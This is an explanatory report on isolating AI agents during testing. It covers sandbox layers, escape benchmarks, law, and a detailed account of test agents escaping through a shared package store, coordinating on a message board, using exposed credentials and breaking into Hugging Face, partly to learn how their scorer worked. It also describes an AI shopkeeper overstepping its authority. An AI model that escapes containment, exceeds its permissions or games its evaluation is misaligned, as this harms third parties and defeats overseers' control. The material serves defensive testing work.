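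Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius had better tools for tracking stock and customers, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

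People still had to step in. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius offered another employee a security job it had no authority to offer, at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive after a colleague claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for the name the employee had suggested.

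Anthropic and Andon Labs had chosen to run the experiment and presumably absorbed the losses, while many customers got cheap or free goods. The invented payment account was more serious because it put customers' money at risk. But the amounts were small, the customers knew that an AI ran the shop, and the agent could not pay for stock without a person's help. Many customers deliberately tried to trick the agent, so the results are a better guide to how it handles pressure than to how it would treat ordinary shoppers. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the same experiment in their newsroom, and they too found ways to get free stock.

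### Consent from people as well as owners

An owner can give permission to test a computer, but can't consent for everyone the test might affect. Stanford agreed to tests of its machines, but the students and staff who used them had not individually agreed, which is a good reason for the ban on phishing and lockouts. Two university experiments went ahead without even the equivalent of an owner's permission. In both, the researchers argued that asking would have spoiled the result.

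In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip a weakness into Linux, the widely used open-source operating system. They sent its maintainers a few flawed patches, or proposed changes to the code, under invented names. In April 2021 the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman objected to further patches from the same research group and blocked contributions from the university. Developers then rechecked hundreds of the university's earlier patches, most of which were sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

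The researchers had argued that they were studying the review process rather than the reviewers, that they told the maintainers about each flaw before anyone could adopt the patch, and that the university's ethics board did not consider the work human research. None of the flawed patches entered Linux. But the review process consisted of people reading emails, and the researchers used those people's time and trust without asking. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports a similar deception in July 2026, when an agent under test at AISI used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept malicious code.

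The other experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there to see how persuasive they were. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a model first used the earlier posts of the person it was answering to guess their age, sex and politics. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI-written comments.

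The researchers said that AI persuasion was an important risk to study under real conditions, and that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently. They also said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. The moderators replied that nobody comes to a discussion forum to be psychologically manipulated without their knowledge. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using existing posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its users. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

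The researchers were right that full disclosure to every participant would have changed what they measured, but they could still have asked someone for permission. When a company tests its staff with fake phishing emails, the employees don't know the date, but someone responsible for them has approved the test, set limits and arranged to tell them afterwards. Minnesota's researchers could have approached senior Linux developers, and Zurich's could have approached the moderators. A refusal would have been a reason to find another design. Such approval is weaker than each person's own consent, and seems acceptable only when the likely harm is small. A fake phishing email probably meets that standard, but an invented account of rape does not, because the strangers reading it may have survived rape themselves.

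### The law in December 2026

Permission also separates a penetration test from a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to see. The Court left open whether a written limit is enough to put something off limits or a technical barrier is needed, so a tester should have both.

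In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. It is a more serious offence to knowingly carry out an unauthorised act on a computer with intent to impair it, or while being reckless about impairing it.

These laws depend on what a person intended or knew, which makes them awkward to apply when an agent goes beyond what was authorised. If an agent enters a stranger's server during an otherwise authorised test, the tester may have neither intended it nor known about it. Prosecutors could then struggle to bring a criminal case, though the stranger might still sue. A tester who sees the agent enter the server and lets the run continue is in a much weaker position.

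The EU's AI Act focuses on how AI systems affect people and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps that exemption after the amendments of July 2026, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

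Article 60 of the Act governs such tests for high-risk systems outside the regulatory sandboxes described below. It has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. A national authority must approve the provider's plan, which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, sets out the test's aims, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring. The test can normally last six months and be extended once by another six. Participants generally must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A new provision, *Article 60a*, lets member states allow similar tests for more kinds of regulated product.

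European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) sets December 2, 2027 as the start date for most duties on stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI built into regulated products as a safety component, the date is August 2, 2028. A company that tests a recruitment agent on real applicants now has to follow the testing rules, even though most of the rules for the finished product don't apply yet.

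Article 60 probably would not cover a trial like the one at Stanford. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. An agent that looks for weaknesses in a consenting owner's network is also not obviously a high-risk system. Computer crime law and the owner's written permission matter more for such a trial.

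The Act's "regulatory sandbox" is a legal arrangement, not a technical one. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes it as a place to test systems in realistic conditions before launch, under the control of a competent authority. The company and the authority agree on a plan, which may include tests on real people. An agent in a regulatory sandbox can therefore have an open internet connection. Running an agent in a sealed virtual machine does not by itself put it under a regulator's supervision.

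## Building an isolated test environment

A technical sandbox, unlike a regulatory one, has to contain the agent whatever it tries. AISI's guidance, published with its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, classifies isolation along three axes. *Tooling* covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code at all. *Host* isolation stops the agent from accessing or damaging the machine running the sandbox. *Network* isolation controls its contact with other systems, including the internet. A sandbox can be strict on one axis and lax on another, and AISI expects technical leads and the senior people responsible to choose the right combination for each evaluation. At the time, AISI was mainly worried that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. Defences against a model that deliberately attacks its sandbox were still a research topic.

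### What each layer stops and what it assumes

The innermost limit is the agent's list of tools. Removing the browser tool takes away one way to reach websites, and an agent that can't run code can't attack much. This limit works only if each tool does no more than the tester intended. That is rarely true of a command line, because the agent can use it to start any program on the machine or write a new one. Hacking tests nearly always include a command line, so they depend on the outer layers.

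The code behind the tools is also part of the boundary. Inspect runs outside the sandbox, but AISI has said agents may one day try to reach its code through injection attacks, which make a program treat data as instructions.

A container keeps the agent away from its host's files and processes only if the kernel it shares with the host has no flaw the agent can exploit and the container has no more privileges than it needs. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that this separation is generally not a strong boundary by itself. The NCSC recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

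An agent that breaks out of a container inside a virtual machine gains control of the virtual machine, a simulated computer that should hold nothing but the test. The tester has to trust the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart) and its settings. For example, sharing a folder with the host for convenience weakens the boundary between the host and the virtual machine. According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest providers of AI computing typically use lightweight virtual machines or a similar extra layer, while much open-source agent software still uses ordinary containers because they are faster and more compatible.

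If the virtual machine fails too, the damage depends on what else is on the host. An agent can take little from a host that runs only one evaluation, but a lot from one that also holds researchers' files or other teams' tests. This layer of protection relies on somebody knowing what the host is running. In a 2024 capture-the-flag test, a misconfigured service on the evaluation host let OpenAI's o1 model read protected files.

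The network boundary is the set of rules that determines which traffic may leave the test environment. It can contain an agent that has taken full control of its own machine, provided the rules run somewhere else, where the agent can't edit them. It works only if all traffic passes through it and every permitted destination is harmless.

Credentials, meaning passwords, access keys and similar tokens, don't fit neatly into any of AISI's three axes, because a valid one can get an agent past any of the other layers. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises testers to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. This works for credentials that testers issue, but not for those that other people have left exposed on the internet, which OpenAI's agents found and used in July 2026.

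Agents can also use information that is not secret in itself. In April 2026 AISI described putting the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Without leaving the sandbox, and despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A tester who wants an agent to believe it works for an ordinary company therefore has to consider what information the sandbox contains as well as how well it is isolated.

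### Shared services and indirect routes

Sealing one machine is easy if the tester knows everything the task needs, because they can install it all before disconnecting the machine and starting the run. This suits an attack on a single known program but is much less suitable for open-ended work because, as AISI points out, it is hard to predict which tools a model will need. An agent analysing a dataset may choose from thousands of software packages, some of which need other packages. Other tasks refer to files stored elsewhere or require the agent to look something up.

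Developers also run these tasks in very large numbers. If every container downloaded its own software from public sites, the process would be slow and unreliable, so developers add shared services, such as the package store and web cache in OpenAI's research environment. Before July, OpenAI controlled that environment's network boundary separately from the containers, and the rules varied by workload. Some workloads were meant to have no internet access.

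This was a sensible design, and certainly better than letting each container contact the internet itself. But a package store that fetches new software on request needs a connection that the sandboxes lack. There are then two possible ways out:

```
Direct:    sandbox --> network boundary (blocks the traffic)

Indirect:  sandbox --> package store --> network boundary
                       (allows the traffic) --> internet
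```

A sandbox has direct outbound access if it can send traffic to the outside itself, and a rule at the boundary can block that traffic. It has indirect outbound access if it can send requests to a permitted service, such as a package store, that then sends its own traffic. The boundary lets the service's traffic through because the service is supposed to use the internet. Normally, the agent can only ask the package store for packages. But if a flaw in the store lets the agent choose where the traffic goes, the agent has internet access even though every boundary rule is working as intended. In July, OpenAI's controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to get out, and the agent then got out through the package store.

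A shared service can also connect sandboxes to each other. OpenAI had given many workloads the same login for the package store, and agents in separate runs used it to leave each other messages. This undermines the test even if nothing reaches the internet, because the score for one run may depend on what an agent learned in another.

Operators of power stations and waterworks have a similar problem with the computers that control their equipment. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* describes a document in which the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, lists shared dependencies that can undermine isolation even where an operator believes the control network is separate. They include storage, network switches, digital certificates, and the services that look up internet names and set computers' clocks. Most of these are routine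 enough to be left off a diagram of a test environment, but a large research cluster probably relies on nearly all of them.

Testers can shrink the indirect route without removing the service. They can fill a package store in advance and then disconnect it, give each run its own copy, or make the store read-only so that agents can't leave anything in it. All of these take storage and staff time, and sooner or later an agent will need a package that nobody thought to include. When a sealed environment lacks something the task requires, the run may fail, and a persistent agent has a reason to look for a way out. In OpenAI's earliest reported case of an agent attacking the package store, in May 2026, the company had unintentionally set an impossible training task, which needed files the agent could not reach.

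### Measured escapes from containers

Marchand and colleagues (AISI and the University of Oxford) built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well models break out of containers. The researchers planted a known type of weakness in each of its 18 tasks. Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight are in the runtime, which starts containers and sets their privileges, and six are in the kernel.

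The container runs inside a virtual machine, and the flag is in the virtual machine's files. An agent that escapes the container can read the flag but is still inside the virtual machine. The prompt instructed the agent to escape the container but didn't specify which weakness to look for. Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

One expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two others, rating them independently, largely agreed. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take less than half an hour, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* puts the hardest tasks at one to two hours. The large models usually escaped at levels 1 and 2, where most of the weaknesses were careless settings common in real systems. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs, with a 95% confidence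 interval from 26% to 56%. No model solved any task at level 4 or 5.

Those results are from March 2026. Within about two months, several stronger models had come out, and the researchers tested them with a budget of 100 million tokens and added the results to the paper. The table's figures for these later models are calculated from the number of runs they failed, assuming each model made all 90 attempts.

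| Model | Tokens per run | Runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | About 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | About 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 64% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |

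Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. The later models had forty times the budget, and in the original tests success rose steadily each time the budget was multiplied, so the table exaggerates how much the models themselves improved. The paper gives two figures for Opus 4.5, 49% in the original results and 56% in the update, without explaining the difference.

GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in its training may have weakened its skills as an agent. It seems at least as likely to me that refusal played a part, since GPT-5.2 used refusal language in about 46% of its runs and stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failures.

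Nearly all the failures of Mythos Preview, the strongest model, have a different explanation. In all 14 of its failed runs, the sandbox stopped responding, typically because the agent had crashed it while attempting an attack. In some runs across the later models, the outer virtual machine crashed too. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That seems fair, but only if somebody treats an unexplained crash as a warning and doesn't just restart the run.

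The benchmark measures ability under conditions that favour the agent. The researchers planted the weaknesses, told the agent to escape and had nobody watching for an attack. Mythos Preview's 84% therefore doesn't show how often it would escape a well-maintained container during ordinary work. The benchmark also leaves out escapes through the hypervisor and attempts to persuade a human operator. But the agents were simple and had no web search, which probably lowered their scores. Every successful escape in the March results used a weakness that was already public, but OpenAI's agents found new ones in July.

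Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an ordinary container as insufficient by default, and the evidence supports them. Many of the original runs cost about $1, so repeated attempts are cheap. Evaluations also involve many runs, so even a low escape rate matters. If one run in a thousand escapes, and the runs are independent, an evaluation with 5,000 runs has a better than 99% chance of at least one escape.

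### Environments rebuilt after July 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a new design in August. Agents now work in virtual-machine sandboxes behind two independent network layers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the controls together provide "defense in depth", so that one failure should not let an agent out. If each network layer failed once in a hundred attacks, independently of the other, both would fail together once in ten thousand. This calculation does not hold if the layers share an administrator's password or both trust the same package store, because a single flaw could then defeat both.

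Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI went further in October by switching its most advanced models to a stored version of the web during training. This removes the need for a live connection behind the web cache, but it also makes training less realistic. A stored page may be enough for a model that has to find a fact, but it goes out of date and can't show what happens after the agent submits a form that nobody recorded.

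The change also delayed training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training runs stayed on hold after the two-week pause, while smaller ones continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the company used the pause to harden its research environments, test them with its own attacks and expand monitoring. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* attributes part of the delay to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

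AISI had a different problem because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on that access, real-time monitoring of runs, and a review of how the institute designs its evaluations and their environments. Staff must now justify internet access case by case, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach once online. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the NCSC.

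The institute stopped the affected evaluations on July 28 and resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September. Its riskiest tests were therefore unavailable for about two months, a long time when new models come out every few weeks. The new rule also brings back the problem that open access was meant to solve, which is that an agent without the tools a human attacker would have may score lower than it would in a criminal's hands. Case-by-case approval seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the score is published with a description of the access the agent had.

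Anthropic also lost about a month of outside testing. *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (The News International, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company resumed external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models around the start of September, with new safeguards.

The cost in money is harder to estimate. Virtual machines generally use more memory than containers and take longer to start, so the same hardware can handle fewer runs at once. Each extra network layer requires staff who understand it and keep its rules up to date. This expense is easy to justify when testing a strong hacking model with its safeguards off. It would be excessive for a weak model filling in spreadsheets, so AISI's toolkit offers containers as well as virtual machines.

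### Checking isolation before a run

Working inside the sandbox, under the same account and settings that the agent will have, the tester tries to reach several outside addresses and confirms that every attempt fails. The tester then confirms that the services the agent is supposed to use still work. Without this second step, a sandbox could pass only because its network connection is broken, and the agent might be able to reach the internet once someone repairs it. The log at the network boundary should contain the refused attempts. If it doesn't, either the logging is faulty or the traffic took another route.

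*Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes a commercial version of this check for agents that run on Microsoft's service. The developer writes a policy on outbound connections, observes the agent's calls in audit mode, then enforces the policy and tests both allowed and denied destinations. A policy left in audit mode would presumably record a forbidden connection without stopping it, so the final check has to run in the same mode as the evaluation. If different workloads have different network rules, as in OpenAI's old environment, the check also has to cover each type of task separately.

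A statement that the environment is offline can't replace any of this, whether it appears in a contract, a design document or the agent's prompt, because it reflects only what its author intended or believed. In Irregular's tests, the prompt wrongly said the sandbox was offline, and a single attempt to load an outside page from inside it would probably have exposed the open connection before the first run. Such a statement also doesn't restrain the agent, and the Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

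The basic check is not enough when the agent is strong. OpenAI's environment would probably have passed it in July, because the direct route was closed. The tester also has to look for indirect routes by listing every service the sandbox can contact and everything those services can contact, then disconnect whatever the task doesn't need. The tester can then have a capable agent try to get out.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its new containment design at large scale. The agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These results are a good reason to run such tests, and they suggest that adding a virtual machine is not enough to isolate an agent.

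Marchand and colleagues warn that a sandbox may still have a weakness even if no agent escapes at one token budget, because an agent with more tokens may find it. The attacking agent should therefore have at least as large a token budget as the agents in the evaluation, and the tester should repeat the attack whenever the environment changes. If a new model is stronger than any model available to attack the sandbox beforehand, the tester can't know in advance whether the sandbox will contain it, and has good reason to start with short runs, no shared services and no credentials worth taking.

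## OpenAI's tests and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox through their shared package store and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. It was the only clear sandbox escape among the incidents of 2026. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

### The test and its intended isolation

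The test was ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues had published in May. Of its 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs, 185 the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and similar browsers, and 193 the Linux kernel. An AI judge checks how each agent got its flag, which makes a large difference to the scores. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 through the intended flaw.

OpenAI ran the benchmark differently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of its agents had budgets large enough for several days of work. Longer runs are a sensible way to look for a model's maximum ability, since Wang and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the standard two-hour limit. But they also give a stuck agent more time to look for a way around the task. As the investigators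 understand it, OpenAI also left out the judge and accepted any correct flag, which the agents did not know.

The filters that normally block hacking requests were off. With OpenAI's default filters on, none of GPT-5.5's attempts had succeeded in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with its filters on. The other was an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the research model a "pre-release model", but a week later it said it had never intended to release the model.

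Each run had its own container with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended agents in different runs to have no contact with each other. The runs shared the package store, which was OpenAI's own installation of the commercial product Artifactory.

### From shared notes to a break-in

The table lists what the agents gained at each stage and the kind of control that failed.

| Date in 2026 | What agents gained | Control that failed |
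|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Contact with agents in other runs | Separation between users of the package store |
| May 26 | Internet access | The store's limits on outgoing requests |
| June 26 | Administrator rights over the store | The store's checks on credentials |
| July 8–9 | Internet access again | The rebuilt store's limits on outgoing requests |
| July 9 | Control of the virtual machine around a container | Container isolation |
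| July 10 | Access to accounts of Hugging Face users | Secrecy of the users' credentials |
| July 11 | The ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers | Safe handling of uploaded datasets |
| July 11–12 | Administrator-level access to groups of servers | Limits on permissions inside the network |

On May 12 an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note in the package store to request a copy. The next day other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own. The shared login let them do this without exploiting a flaw, so this first stage was not strictly a sandbox escape.

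By May 26 agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, with some help from information in the notes. On the same day, agents in an unrelated experiment that allowed some web access used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that episode to the break-in at Hugging Face in July, more than six weeks later.

On June 26, during an ExploitGym evaluation, agents gained administrator rights over the package store and kept them for more than a week. Their activity crashed the store late on July 4. Staff who investigated on July 5 found that somebody had taken it over and shut it down. By July 6 OpenAI had built a replacement, removed the shared login and blocked the functions that the agents had exploited. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Testing resumed on July 7.

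This repair fixed the known flaw, but the new store still served many sandboxes and could still contact the internet, the arrangement that had made the flaw dangerous. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached an outside website through the new store, and by that afternoon agents had found a new way to leave each other messages. Wijk and colleagues report that agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to post on the main message board, so removing the shared login could not have prevented the posts.

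The research model had also been trained while the earlier message board and internet route existed, so replacing the store removed the old messages without undoing what the model had learned. OpenAI's later review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the model's training runs. Repairing a test environment may therefore not be enough if a model has already learned to exploit its weaknesses.

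On July 9 two agents separately gained control of the virtual machines around their containers. OpenAI's outbound rules blocked a direct connection from one of them, but the agent got out through the store, using a zero-day vulnerability. Agents also took over someone's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for further work. The application didn't require a login. Modal says its own platform and isolation were not breached.

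On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Early the next morning, agents extracted internal information, including credentials, from one of the company's servers. That afternoon they ran their own commands on a server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that work together). Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

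Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI found its connection to the intrusion on July 20, after an alert about agents attacking its own systems, and disclosed its role on July 21.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

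OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Roughly 1,200 of them made contact through the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% took part. The figures suggest that contact made an agent much more likely to join, but the agents in contact aren't directly comparable with the rest. They had usually found the board because they were already looking for a way around a task they could not solve as intended.

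The main board began late on July 8, when one such agent, which had noticed others using the same store, posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning an agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and started assigning work to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received assignments that traced back to that agent.

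The agents soon had conventions for sharing files, claiming jobs and vetoing each other's plans. These did not always work: one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, then went ahead because there were none. But Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. For example, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results, which a single agent could not do because its own run would be lost. The investigators did not test how much the cooperation helped overall, and some of it may have been a distraction.

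In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that their actions went beyond the task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A different agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that proposed it accepted the veto. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries, all apparently as small tests.

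The investigation became much more reliable over its three visits. For the first two, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they traced a sample of messages to their authors, most of the authors were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and identified a likely author for six more.

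OpenAI chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13, which left out the events in May and the later attack on its own systems. The review also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the extent of the security damage. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing apart from the redactions they point out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about the text.

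The most serious limit is that there was too much material for people to read, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the analysis. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators saw no specific case of deliberate deception, but could not rule it out. The number of agents in contact is fairly well supported, since it can be checked against the message records, but conclusions about why the agents acted are weaker.

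### Solutions or the scorer

OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to ExploitGym, guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions, and broke in to get them. Its August technical report kept this emphasis, describing agents that tried to cheat by finding answers online.

Wijk and colleagues came to a different view after looking at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, on the morning of July 11. For around 60%, the main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked or to get its source code. For roughly 30%, it was to find solutions or the records of other agents' attempts.

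The two motives overlapped almost completely, as 97 of the 100 agents mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records. GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it in detail, so the 60-to-30 split could easily be wrong.

But other evidence supports the investigators. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution, so they had little reason to look for one. Within hours of setting up the board, the group had a general method for producing the correct flag without attacking the target. But the agents had no way to make a flag look legitimate. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI was not using that judge, so they could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

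The search for solutions therefore seems to explain only part of the attack, and probably the smaller part. Keeping answers off the internet would help against an agent looking for solutions, but it would probably not have stopped these agents, which were trying to find out how the test was marked. Telling them might have removed one reason for the attack, but it would also have revealed that cheating would work, so the tester would need a scorer that could detect cheating.

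Both explanations treat the intrusion as a by-product of trying to score well, and neither suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. The agents apparently gained little from it. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that, by July 13, the agents had discovered a general way past the scorer they imagined. However, many runs ended suddenly early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine, so it isn't clear what those agents would have submitted.

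### The harm each company describes

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it verified that its published software was clean. It had not yet determined whether the intruder had accessed customers' or partners' data. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

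OpenAI's August report says that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system. They changed one private code repository and proposed another change to it, which never reached the working product.

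The two accounts are compatible, since Hugging Face wrote only days after the intrusion, while OpenAI had another month to investigate. But OpenAI's later account makes the harm look worse. Agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and one agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, where strangers could see them at least briefly.

The incident also affected other organisations, but less severely. OpenAI says its agents used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and one for storage, and only read data in the other two. OpenAI has no evidence of wider damage to those services.

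OpenAI says that its products and its customers' data were unaffected, but agents did compromise its research systems. On July 19, agents in later runs gained administrator control of a cluster in its cloud and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. They also created connections that may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI treats this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but some of the agents used access material that earlier agents had left in the package store.

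Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. To work out what had happened, it used AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The attacking agents had been running without such filters. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

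### Separate sandboxes that shared a service

Each run had its own container, but all the runs shared the store, and an agent could affect another run by leaving something there. Nobody had intended to connect the runs this way.

A test with a thousand connected agents should be judged by what the group can do, which may be far more than a tester would expect from any single run. If runs are independent, one escape does not make others more likely. In July it did, because hundreds of agents could soon use what one had discovered. On the morning of July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. After one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the figure rose rapidly to more than 90%.

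The store also connected runs that took place at different times. Some of the agents that used leftover access material on July 19 were based on a different internal model, which had not been used in the earlier attack. Deleting a container at the end of a run therefore does not isolate that run from later ones if the agent has left files in a service they will use. Tests of a weak model and a strong one should not share such a service, because the weak model may gain access to what the strong one found.

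Some agents worked together on the intended solutions, although each was supposed to work alone. Their scores may be useful evidence of what a group can do, but the tester would have to plan for group work and record which agents contributed.

Giving each run its own store would probably have prevented most of the contact. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through Artifactory, and the investigators found only a small minority elsewhere. Closing only that board would not have been enough, because agents had set up another in a different part of the store about five hours earlier, and some later exchanged files through outside services. Agents with internet access can use almost any site that accepts uploads in place of the store.

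Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. That forecast seems right, because these agents found new flaws in a store that OpenAI had just repaired. But the case is weaker evidence that containment is hopeless, because the rules on direct connections held and OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment where its agents run.

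## Tests connected to the internet by mistake and by design

OpenAI's agents had to defeat a working control before they could attack Hugging Face. In the other incidents that came to light in 2026, the internet connection was already open when the run began. Irregular, which builds test environments for several AI developers, had left it open by mistake, and AISI had opened it on purpose.

### Four incidents in Irregular's environments

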